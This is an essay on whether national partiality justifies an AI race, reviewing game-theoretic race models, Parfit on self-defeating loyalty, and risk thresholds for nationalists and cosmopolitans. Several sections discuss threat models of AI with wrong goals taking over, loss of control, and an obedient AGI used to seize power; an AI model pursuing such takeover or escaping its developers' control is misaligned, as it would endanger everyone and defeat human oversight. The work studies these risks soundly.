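The interests of future generations might demand a great deal of people alive today. In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen describes a simple economic model in which a generation that counts all later ones equally should save about 97.5% of its output, though a more realistic estimate might be up to 50%. A government that took half of everyone's income for the future would fail many of its living citizens. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if morality limits how much anyone must sacrifice, present societies are nowhere near the limit. Their reply is enough to justify spending much more on AI safety, but it doesn't settle how much of its budget a nation may reserve for living citizens.

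### Does this license fanaticism?

A further worry is that anyone can justify almost anything by invoking the whole future. Greaves and MacAskill ask the reader to choose between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many. But a health minister who took it would almost certainly let a thousand citizens die for nothing. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for accepting such gambles, however small the chance, if the payoff is large enough.

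Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail, and they don't claim to have settled it. One of their replies draws on work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Suppose the minister starts with a thousand certain lives and considers a series of gambles, each offering a thousand times as many lives but 1% less likely to succeed than the last. Every step looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 steps the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion. If she refuses the last gamble, she must at some point refuse to trade a 1% smaller chance for a thousand times as many lives. To avoid fanaticism altogether, she has to refuse at some step however large the gain is, and that timidity seems irrational too.

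They also reply that the probabilities in AI policy may not be tiny. People wear helmets to guard against the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, and this isn't considered fanatical. Greaves and MacAskill think it reasonable to believe that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. On that figure, a $10,000 donation would have a one-in-ten-billion chance, which looks fanatical. So the worry about fanaticism applies much more to private donors than to the American or Chinese government, whose decisions could plausibly change the risk by far more than one in a million.

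The one-in-100,000 figure is a judgement made without any record of past AI catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is little objective guidance for such numbers. An official who wants to win an argument can choose a probability that suits her side, whether she claims that safety testing could save the whole future or that the whole future depends on her country winning the race.

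If she says the latter, she has given up national partiality for a better-values claim with enormous stakes. She might even propose to disable every rival's laboratories by force for humanity's sake. In a footnote about the guillotine, Greaves and MacAskill reject such reasoning because constraints against atrocities are close to absolute and there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. An official who wants to attack her rivals would likewise have to explain why inspections or an agreement couldn't achieve nearly as much.

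### Are descendants in a thousand years still compatriots?

A patriot might object that the argument so far treats all future people as strangers, when many of them will be her own nation's descendants, and that she may care more about the generations closest to her. Economists call the second idea pure time preference, which means giving less weight to people's welfare merely because they live later. The economist William Nordhaus used a rate of 1.5% a year in his work on climate change. At that rate, a person living 500 years from now counts for about 1/1,710 as much as a person today, and one living in a thousand years for about one three-millionth.

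In *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, Mogensen defends a milder version based on kinship. People may care more about their children than their grandchildren, and more about their grandchildren than later descendants. As Derek Parfit pointed out, only the extra concern that people have for their relatives fades, so a remote descendant still counts as much as a living stranger. People may therefore give those living in 500 years a weight of 1/1,710 only if they would also put one of their own relatives above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen thinks shows too much "clan loyalty". He suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500.

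The same point applies to compatriots. An American in the year 3026 may be no more to today's Americans than a foreigner is, but she can't be less. Whether she is more depends on the ground of the special duty:

- If it is kinship, the tie will blur. A thousand years is about forty generations, so her family tree will have about a trillion places for ancestors from our time. Far fewer people are alive today, so the same people must fill many of those places, and some of them will probably be Chinese, Nigerian and Brazilian.
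- If it is a shared state, the tie lasts only as long as the state does. The United States is 250 years old, and hardly any government of the year 1026 survives in a recognisable form.
- If it is a fair return for past sacrifices, people in 3026 will have made none for us, though we may have made some for them.
- If it is a shared national project, the tie could last longer. According to Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, the philosopher Avner de-Shalit thinks people should put nearer generations first to the extent that they belong to the same moral community across time. That community would weaken as language and values change.

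So descendants in a thousand years are probably compatriots only in a weak sense, if at all. This barely affects the case for preventing extinction. Even at Mogensen's lowest weight of 1/500, 10^16 future lives count as much as 20 trillion present ones. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a thousand would then be worth 20 billion present lives, more than twice the number of people now alive.

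Lloyd reaches a similar result but goes further, arguing that closeness in time always strengthens duties such as the duty to save lives. He imagines a person trapped in a bunker who can stop either a missile that will kill 5,000 people in five days or one that will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people he asked would stop the earlier missile. But he compares closeness in time to shared nationality, and very few philosophers think duties to compatriots are our only duties. A general duty to save people remains, so the weight given to future people levels off above zero. Otherwise it would eventually be right to save one person today rather than a billion in the distant future. He also discusses a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick in which the median respondent thought that saving 324 lives in a hundred years was as good as saving 100 this year. Such a mild preference wouldn't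 greatly reduce the weight of future lives, though a single survey can't establish what people generally believe.

Whether future Americans count as compatriots matters much more if dominance is permanent. Suppose a lasting American lead would give every American 4 units of benefit and take 1 unit from each of the world's 7.9 billion other people, in every generation for a thousand years. If an American counts ten times as much as a foreigner in every generation, the lead is worth having, because each generation's weighted gain (13.6 billion) exceeds its loss (7.9 billion). If Americans count ten times as much for only the first three generations and equally after that, the first three generations have a net gain of about 17 billion, and the next 37 have a net loss of about 242 billion. So someone whose partiality fades with time could want her country to lead for her grandchildren's sake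 and still oppose making the lead permanent.

Mogensen also describes a standpoint from which national partiality disappears. He imagines two mothers who can save two of three drowning people, but only by working together. Each has a child in the water, and the third person is a stranger to both. Neither mother has a special reason to save the other's child, but together they have most reason to save both children. Mogensen suggests that everyone alive today may likewise together have most reason to favour the next generation over later ones, because it consists of their children. He thinks this standpoint suits problems that need international coordination, including risks from AI. From this standpoint, no living person is a stranger, so a negotiator who adopted it could put today's children first without putting American or Chinese children first. Mogensen leaves open whether the reasons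 people have together bind each of them separately. A government could therefore accept his argument and still ask why it should stop favouring its own citizens when it acts alone.

### Why extinction is a special case

Human extinction would kill everyone, including all Americans and all Chinese people, so national partiality alone never favours it. Someone who gives compatriots a weight of 10 and foreigners a weight of 1 would count extinction as a greater loss than someone who gives everyone a weight of 1. Even a patriot who cared about nobody abroad would lose everyone she cared about, as well as the nation and whatever project it had handed down. She can conclude that her government should prevent extinction without accepting that the stakes for all humanity outweigh duties to compatriots.

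That argument makes more difference when a catastrophe would spare the home country. If an AI-designed virus threatened the whole world but only Americans had a vaccine, a capped or shrinking weight on compatriots' interests would require the American government to do far more for foreigners than a large multiplier would. Partial and impartial people also disagree about permanent domination by one country, since that country's citizens might benefit from it.

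Lange reports that some philosophers think people may give their adversaries' interests less weight than those of strangers. But even if a rival's citizens counted for nothing, extinction would still be terrible because compatriots would die too. Accepting the Cold War slogan "better dead than red" also requires believing that life under the rival would be worse than death, and the compatriots who would die for that belief may not share it.

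Partiality can still lead someone to accept a *risk* of extinction. A man with a terminal illness has little to lose if humanity dies out in ten years, and he may gain decades of life if faster AI development produces a cure. This reason is much weaker for his nation, which includes children with seventy years ahead of them. But a nation could also gain wealth or safety from a policy that slightly endangers everyone. How much danger a patriot would accept depends on what she expects her compatriots to gain and how badly she thinks they would fare if a rival won.

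## When rival nations claim the same permission

If national partiality allows one government to do something in pursuit of advanced AI, it seems to allow a rival government to do the same. Most philosophers who defend national partiality accept this symmetry, so they need to explain what should happen when two nations use the same permission against each other.

### A permission for one nation or for all

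McMahan calls nationalists "universalist" if they hold that, with perhaps a few exceptions, people everywhere may value their own nation, favour its members and want it to govern itself. "Particularist" nationalists make these claims only for their own nation. Some think their nation is uniquely worthy. Others think each community's morality applies only within that community, so they neither endorse nor condemn the nationalism of foreigners.

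Suppose a Chinese official thinks that China alone may put its own people first in AI. If his reason is that China is *his* country, an American can give the same reason for favouring America. If he cites China's record of reducing poverty, he is appealing to something anyone could admire, which makes his argument a better-values claim. McMahan thinks the view that only one's own nation may be partial isn't worth discussing, since it implies that everyone else has a duty to submit. The official could instead hold that moral standards don't apply across borders, but then he couldn't say that Americans are wrong to hold China back.

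Universalist nationalism is at least consistent. Two chess players may both try to win, though only one can, and neither wrongs the other by trying. An American universalist can work for an American lead while accepting that her Chinese counterpart may work against her. She can object to China stealing chip designs, but not to China wanting to be first. But unlike chess, a race to build a dangerous technology can leave both sides worse off than if neither had taken part.

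### Parfit on self-defeating loyalty

Parfit (1979), in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?*, asked whether people could achieve their own moral aims less well by doing what they believe they ought to do. He developed his answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). By common-sense morality he means the view that we have special obligations to our children, clients, fellow citizens and others related to us in certain ways. In his most extreme example, two strangers who can't communicate each have four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. Each parent does better for their own family by saving one of their own, whatever the other does. So both save one of their own, and two children live. Six would have lived if each had saved three of the other's.

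Each parent has lost three children instead of one. People who think all children matter equally will regret this result, but so will a parent who cares only about her own. The argument therefore applies to patriots too, since it doesn't assume that foreigners matter as much as compatriots. Parfit notes that most governments believe they should give priority to their own citizens, and that in several ways this can be worse for all their citizens than if no government did so. This is true even though officials are acting for other people, just as two prisoners can both end up with longer sentences if their lawyers each put their own client first.

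Parfit concludes that people should revise common-sense morality where it defeats itself. In these cases, each person should stop giving priority to her own people if she believes that enough others will stop too. "Enough" means the smallest number whose joint restraint would leave even their own people better off than if everyone had put their own people first. With only two rivals, both must stop. He makes an exception for some extreme cases involving parents, who may love their child too much to let the child die, and who on the whole do better to keep that love. He thinks governments should be able to stop giving their citizens priority when doing so would benefit all their citizens.

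A defender of common-sense morality could reply that it guides individuals, and that no individual controls what everyone does together. Parfit accepts this defence for self-interest theory, which concerns what is rational for each person. He rejects it for morality because, on most views, morality concerns how we should all act. In *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?*, Adams (1989) strongly disagrees with Parfit's claim that common-sense morality fails in its own terms.

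But Parfit also makes a point that doesn't require anyone to revise their morality. If the two parents could talk, each could best protect their own children by promising to save the other's, on condition that the other promised the same. Similarly, an American and a Chinese patriot could both want their governments to make a deal, each for the sake of their own compatriots.

### A two-nation game

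Suppose two nations each decide whether to race or to hold back, for example by testing their current AI systems thoroughly before they train stronger ones. If both hold back, each gets 3 units of benefit. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each government also cares somewhat about the rival's people, so it adds *a* times the rival's payoff to its own, where *a* is a concern weight. A weight of 1/3 means a government counts its own people three times as much as the rival's.

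| Concern weight *a* | Both hold back | Race while the rival holds back | Hold back while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3 + 3*a* and racing is worth 4, so holding back is better when *a* is above 1/3. If the rival races, holding back is worth 4*a* and racing is worth 2 + 2*a*, so racing is better when *a* is below 1.

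When both governments have weights below 1/3, each therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Yet both would prefer mutual restraint by their own partial standards, so their partiality is self-defeating in the way Parfit describes. With a weight of 0.2, for example, each ends up with 2.4, when mutual restraint would have given it 3.6.

When both weights are between 1/3 and 1, each government wants to do whatever the other does. Mutual restraint is stable, since neither gains by being the first to race. Mutual racing is also stable, since neither wants to be the only one holding back. What happens depends on trust. A government with a weight of 0.5 should hold back only if it thinks the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back. With a weight of 0.8, a chance of about 22% is enough. (The general threshold is 2 − 2*a* divided by 1 + *a*.)

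Even complete impartiality between the two nations doesn't guarantee restraint. If the rival races, the two payoffs add up to 4 whether or not one's own nation races, so a government with a weight of 1 has no reason to prefer racing or holding back. But if mutual racing gave each nation only 1.5, a government with a weight above 0.6 would hold back even against a rival that was racing.

One very partial government can also be enough to start a race. If the Chinese government had a weight of 0.5 and the American government a weight of 0.1, America would race regardless of what China did. China, expecting this, would race too. The same would happen if the weights were swapped.

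### What raises the risk in "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents an early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a skill level and chooses its safety precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's precautions are 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

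A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. National partiality can raise enmity, because a partial government cares less about benefits to the rival's people. Fear of the rival can also raise it, as can an impartial belief that the rival would rule the world badly.

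Suppose skill levels vary between 0 and 1 and no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Two teams with an enmity of 1 will then each take half of the possible precautions, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If their enmity is 0.5, they take complete precautions and the chance falls to zero. Risk also falls in the model if winning depends more on skill than on cutting corners. The percentages follow from simple assumptions and aren't predictions of real laboratories' behavior.

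Knowing more about the teams' skill can increase the danger, because a team that sees a rival close behind has a strong incentive to cut corners. If skill varies between 0 and 2 and two teams have an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows anyone's skill, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows both.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes this result by adding luck, so that a weaker nation sometimes wins. When even a small lead almost guarantees victory, the race is still more dangerous if rivals know each other's abilities than if each knows only its own. When luck matters more, shared knowledge makes the race safer, because nations that discover a large gap in ability compete less. In both cases, enmity between the nations makes the race less safe.

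They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. When the United States learned in 1961 that the Air Force was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits their model, but they chose it as an example, so it doesn't test the model. If they are right, publishing the results of AI capability tests would usually calm a race. But it could intensify a race between nations that are nearly level and believe a small lead would bring a decisive strategic advantage.

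Newer models disagree about whether danger discourages racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and his co-author Koh, models two firms that face a common risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, a catastrophe would hurt both players, so the risk cancels out when each compares its options, and competition can push both to deploy AI that they expect to do more harm than good. Much seems to depend on whether a government believes that waiting would make a catastrophe less likely. If it is sure that its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, it has little reason to wait.

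### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), works out when the race to AGI has this structure. In its model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. Accelerating improves a country's chance of building AGI first, but makes the AGI riskier for both.

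Suppose coming first is worth 100 to a country and coming second is worth 20. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, a gain worth 24 (30% of the 80-point difference). But if either country accelerates, both face more danger. If the expected harm to each is below 24, each accelerates whatever the other does. If it is above 24, they can also settle on a normal pace, but a race remains possible because once one country accelerates, both bear the harm anyway, so the other might as well accelerate too. For the same reason, greater danger alone may not end a race that has already begun.

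*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, is more pessimistic about the United States and China. Cooperation would bring them the most economic growth, but in the one-off version of Root's game each does better by sabotaging the other. The rivalry worsens when he adds "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI, repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike. When he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or AI with the wrong goals, the two countries may have reason to cooperate on preventing the spread of AGI.

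Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, compare AI competition to a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter does best to join the stag hunt if the others do, and to hunt rabbits if they don't. Babic and Wong point out that many countries can use the same AI model at once. In their comparison, the stag represents both the gains from trade in AI and the joint prevention of mistakes, such as an escalation that begins when one side overestimates the threat from the other.

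This is convincing for medicines and office software, but less so for military dominance, since two nations can't both dominate each other. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage will think that Babic and Wong have left out the biggest prize. But the structure of the game depends on the players' attitudes as well as on the technology. With the payoffs in the two-nation game above, nations with a concern weight below 1/3 face a prisoner's dilemma, and those with a weight between 1/3 and 1 face a stag hunt. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the prisoner's dilemma for a different reason, arguing that racing is against the racer's own interest.

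### Partiality on condition of reciprocity

A government can apply Parfit's proposal by holding back for as long as its rival does. It can still care more about its own citizens, because they benefit from the rival's restraint. The arrangement works best when the nations meet repeatedly. Suppose they repeat the two-nation game, each can see what the other did, and each will race forever once the other has raced. Even governments with a concern weight of 0 will then hold back if the chance of another round is always above one half.

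Abraham and colleagues similarly find that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. As AGI comes closer, the threat of future punishment becomes a weaker deterrent, because the winner may soon be too powerful to punish. So the two governments would probably find an agreement easier to keep if they started it years before AGI rather than months before.

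There is some evidence that people respond to a rival's restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified race chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The participants weren't running governments, so this is only suggestive. But it makes sense that restraint would be hardest for the nation that is behind, so an American proposal that both sides stop where they are would be harder for China than for the United States.

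Each government also needs a way to check that the other is keeping its promise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing promotes secrecy, which would make such checks harder. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

Resilience can partly replace trust. Suppose better cyberdefences raise the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1.5, and the rest of the two-nation game stays the same. A government with a concern weight of 0.8 then gets 4.7 by holding back against a racing rival and 3.6 by racing too. Any government with a weight above 2/3 would now hold back whatever it expected the rival to do. But better defences also reduce the harm a lone racer does to its rival, which makes racing alone easier to justify. A government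 with a weight of 0.5 would now race against a rival that held back (4.75 against 4.5), so resilience doesn't remove the need for an agreement.

### Rules that every nation could accept

A Kantian would ask which permissions a nation could want every nation to have. "Any nation may seek to dominate the rest" fails this test for most nations, because they would expect others to dominate them. "Any nation may develop AI within limits that outsiders can inspect" has a better chance of passing. The universalist nationalist can accept such limits without giving up her partiality, just as a parent can accept school admission rules that apply to everyone's children.

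Very strong nations are harder to persuade. Parfit observes that the rich and powerful, who have bodyguards and personal attendants, could rationally want a world in which nobody helps strangers in distress. A nation with a large lead could be in a similar position. Suppose mutual racing would give the leader 3.5 and its rival 0.5, while mutual restraint would give each nation 3. If the leader's concern weight is below 0.2, it prefers the race. Racing then no longer defeats the aims of *both* nations, so Parfit's argument gives the leader no reason to change its view.

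Parfit concedes that he can't demand that people who already hold a morality favouring their own choose rules as if they didn't know which nation was theirs. An opponent of the AI race therefore has to give the leading nation other reasons against racing, such as that it is wrong to endanger outsiders or that its lead may not last.

Chinese critics make a related complaint about American policy. In an October 2026 opinion article in the Global Times, the director of a cyberspace governance institute at Fudan University accuses Washington of "hegemonic anxiety". The author argues that Americans who demand an unchallengeable lead treat China's progress itself as a threat. China responds to their restrictions by building up its own technology and defences, which Washington may then treat as a new threat. The author also fears that "arms control" could become a way to write America's present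 advantages into international rules. The article calls instead for reciprocal constraints, which could include common procedures for reporting incidents and for testing whether AI agents exceed their permissions.

This is a good objection to a policy that considers America safe only if nobody can challenge it. At most one nation can be safe in that sense, so the policy can't be a rule for every nation. The objection is weaker against an American who wants neither America nor China to be able to dominate the other. The author is also more specific about what America should give up than about what China should, and insists that China won't give up its right to develop advanced technology. That right may be legitimate, but if it has no limits, America can claim the same right.

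The two sides could also disagree about what counts as reciprocal. If both stopped training stronger models for a year, they would give up the same amount of time, but America would keep its lead. If they agreed to the same cap on capability, China could catch up while America waited. A Chinese official could call the first rule unfair, and an American official the second, without either objecting to equal treatment.

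### Do better values break the symmetry?

If one nation would lead better than its rival, the two sides' claims are no longer equally good, and impartial people in the rival nation have reason to want that nation to lead. But this wouldn't show that it has a stronger permission to be partial. As McMahan points out, members of a more admirable nation don't have stronger reasons to favour one another.

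Both sides can sincerely claim to have better values. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two governments that care equally about everyone still have an enmity of 1 if each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster. They will cut corners just as two selfish governments with the same enmity would. Cosmopolitan impartiality therefore removes one cause of a race but doesn't settle disagreements about who would use power well.

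Even if a nation is right that its values are better than its rival's, racing may not be justified. Suppose a lead by the better nation is worth 100 to the world and a lead by its rival is worth 60. If each is equally likely to win, the expected value is 80. Racing might raise the better nation's chance of winning to 70%, and the expected value to 88. But if racing also adds a 10% chance of a disaster worth 0, the expected value falls to about 79. The better nation should prefer a slower contest, even though it might lose. If the two possible leads differed more in value, or the added risk were smaller, racing could still be worth it.

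### Where this leaves third countries

The universalist permission also applies to Brazilians and Nigerians, though they have little chance of winning a race against America or China. If many more nations used it to build the most advanced AI, everyone might be in more danger. In one case in *Racing to the Precipice*, no team knows anyone's skill, enmity is 0.5 and skill varies between 0 and 1. The risk of disaster is then zero with two teams, 33% with three and 60% with five. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

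These results give third countries a reason to join a common project or accept limits on their own. But America and China can't reasonably ask them to stay out of the race while continuing to race each other. That would repeat the particularist's claim for two nations instead of one. On Parfit's revised principle, a third country should hold back if it expects enough others to do so, and it can hardly expect this while America and China are racing.

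Third countries have some bargaining power. Babic and Wong mention Saudi Arabia's energy, specialised AI applications from France and Israel, and India's engineers. If these countries worked together, they could ask for a say in safety rules and for access to medicines and models in return for what they supply.

Rival nations would need to negotiate about access as well as speed. America and China could agree not to race, verify each other's restraint and still keep the best chips and models from everyone else. Both would then satisfy the condition of reciprocity towards each other, but an Indian hospital might be worse off than if they had competed to sell it their systems. An agreement acceptable to every nation would also have to give third countries a fair share of the benefits.

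## Where nationalists and cosmopolitans agree and split on AI risk

Here, a nationalist is anyone who gives compatriots extra weight. Nationalists and cosmopolitans can oppose an AI race for the same reasons, and they can also both support one. A simple formula shows when they will agree.

### How much risk each would accept

Suppose a government is deciding whether to race. There are *N* compatriots and *M* foreigners. Racing would benefit each compatriot by *g* and each foreigner by *f*, but it would also add a probability *q* of a catastrophe that harms everyone by 1. The government gives each compatriot a weight of *w* and each foreigner a weight of 1.

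The weighted benefit of racing is *wNg* + *Mf*. The weighted harm it should expect is *q*(*wN* + *M*). It should race only if the benefit is larger than the harm, which means:

*q* < (*wNg* + *Mf*) / (*wN* + *M*)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of *g* and *f* that gives the compatriots' gain more weight as *w* rises. So the highest risk a person should accept lies between *g* and *f*, whatever her value of *w*.

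The United States has 340 million people, against 8 billion elsewhere. Suppose racing gives each American a gain of 0.06. If the catastrophe would take 40 years from a typical American's life, that gain is worth about 2.4 extra years. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The table shows the highest added risk each person would accept, depending on what racing does for foreigners.

| Weight on compatriots | Foreigners lose 0.01 each | Foreigners gain nothing | Foreigners gain 0.03 each | Foreigners gain 0.06 each |
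|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cosmopolitan) | None | 0.24% | 3.1% | 6% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 6% |
| Only compatriots count | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

If foreigners gain nothing, an American who counts only compatriots accepts about 25 times as much risk as a cosmopolitan. If foreigners gain half as much as Americans, she accepts about twice as much. If everyone gains equally, *w* drops out of the formula, so a nationalist and a cosmopolitan who agree about the facts should make the same choice.

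A cosmopolitan could even accept more risk than a nationalist, because AI doctors might do more for countries with few human doctors than for America. If each foreigner gained 0.08, a cosmopolitan would accept a risk of up to 7.9%, while someone who counted only Americans would still accept at most 6%.

The formula ignores how gains and losses are distributed among compatriots and among foreigners. Racing may bring great gains to investors and losses to other Americans, and it may help Canadians while harming the Chinese. The formula also ignores any right foreigners may have not to bear the risk. It treats the weight on compatriots as a fixed multiplier, and capping that weight would bring the nationalist closer to the cosmopolitan. If the loss of future generations made the catastrophe ten times as bad, every limit in the table would fall to a tenth, and someone who counted only compatriots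 would accept a risk of at most 0.6%.

The rival also has no separate term, but its behavior affects both *q* and *g*. The relevant risk is the risk that racing *adds*. If China would build the same dangerous system anyway, an American race might add little risk, and the gain to Americans might include escaping Chinese domination. If American restraint would lead China to slow down, racing would add much more risk. Two people who give the same weight to compatriots can therefore disagree completely about racing because they expect China to do different things.

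### Does self-interest already rule out racing?

In the example, even someone who cares about nobody abroad should oppose racing once it adds more than a 6% risk. Several philosophers argue that a race to superintelligence would be that bad for the country that raced. If they are right, cosmopolitans don't have to talk nationalists out of their partiality to get them to oppose a race.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant their opponents four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who that is, and a rival is racing or likely to race. They argue that racing would still endanger the winner.

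Advocates of racing often hope that technical research will solve alignment, the problem of making AI act as its developers intend. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this would remove only one danger, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. A small group could still misuse an obedient AGI to seize power, a frightened rival could start a war to stop the project, and people could gradually hand over control to AI because their competitors were doing so. Preventing these outcomes requires laws and treaties, which take time to establish.

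Racing also makes the technical research harder. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use if the government won't stop development in response.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether a lead in AI would let a country dominate its rivals. The country may need to be many steps ahead, and rivals could catch up by stealing its models or could sabotage its data centres. They admit that none of these arguments is conclusive.

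They summarise the argument by adjusting the payoffs of the two-nation game, in which a self-interested government does best to race whatever its rival does. The extra danger lowers the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1, doubts about the prize lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, and the benefits of cooperation raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. A government that holds back while its rival races still gets 0. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but taken literally, the numbers imply that a government that cares only about its own people should now hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too.

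Without the last change, a government would get 3 from either choice if its rival held back, and would do better by racing if its rival raced. Any doubt about the rival would be enough to make it race. So on these numbers, danger and a doubtful prize don't rule out racing by themselves. The argument also needs either large gains from cooperation or a catastrophe so bad that being left behind is better than a mutual race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention the second possibility in a footnote.

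They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic and, writing in 2025, didn't think the United States and China were in a race to AGI, partly because researchers were still moving between the leading laboratories and countries. In October 2026, they and Matthew Rendall wrote in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They added that a country that provokes a race may lose it, and that it may also end up in an unintended war because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and both sides could expect to win.

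*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the case for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If so, China would have reason to see an American project as a mortal threat and might attack it before it was finished. If American security were too weak to prevent theft, China could copy the system instead, and America would have no lead.

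The American system would probably have to improve extremely fast to beat every other army and AI system, and that speed would make it harder to control. If its developers did control it, those few people could overpower Congress and the courts. An American who wants her country to win in order to protect its democracy could therefore lose that democracy.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a country gets a payoff of 10 if neither country races, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. A self-interested government should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They conclude that an agreement can work without perfect inspections. But they made up the payoffs, and a government that doubted the dangers would use different ones. They also assume that governments are rational and well informed, which makes an agreement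 look easier than it may be. A government that underestimates the risk of losing control could race against its own interests.

Their argument also covers only a race to superintelligence. They accept that the United States could seek a general technological advantage over China without such a race, so a nationalist could agree with them and still want American companies to sell the world's best medical and office software.

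*The Manhattan Trap* includes a case in which national interest and humanity's interest diverge. In this case, America is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. America also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. A government that considers loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. Humanity would have more reason to fear loss of control, since it would survive Chinese dominance.

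But a selfish American might also want to hold back. Suppose China would have a 10% chance of losing control too. If America held back, there would then be a 2% chance that China lost control and an 18% chance that it became dominant. Going ahead would be better for Americans only if Chinese dominance were more than about 44% as bad for them as losing control. A patriot who would much rather live under Chinese dominance than die should prefer to hold back, however little she cares about foreigners.

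Some opponents of racing think it would be bad for Americans even if AI stayed under control. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* sets aside misuse and misalignment and still concludes that a push to win is "all but guaranteed" to bring catastrophe to the American people. It asks American readers to imagine that China is ahead, which is a good way to understand why a rival might strike first. But "all but guaranteed" is far too confident, since governments have often tolerated frightening weapons programmes rather than start a war. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes the more modest claim that Washington's winner-takes-all view of AI raises the risk of conflict with China, possibly over Taiwan.

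### How bad must losing control be?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates when a self-interested country would pause developing superintelligence. In its model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hurts both. A country that pauses can still win, and if it does, its AI will be completely safe.

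They measure the cost of losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe win. For two evenly matched countries, their formulas give these results:

| Assumptions | Cost above which a mutual pause is stable | Cost above which each pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The loser gets nothing, and ability mostly decides who wins | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser gets 30% of the winner's benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
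| The loser gets nothing, but luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Under the assumptions in the top row, both countries race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each wants to do what the other does, so the result depends on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9, both pause. A country that considers human extinction a hundred times as bad as victory is good would therefore pause even if it cared nothing about foreigners.

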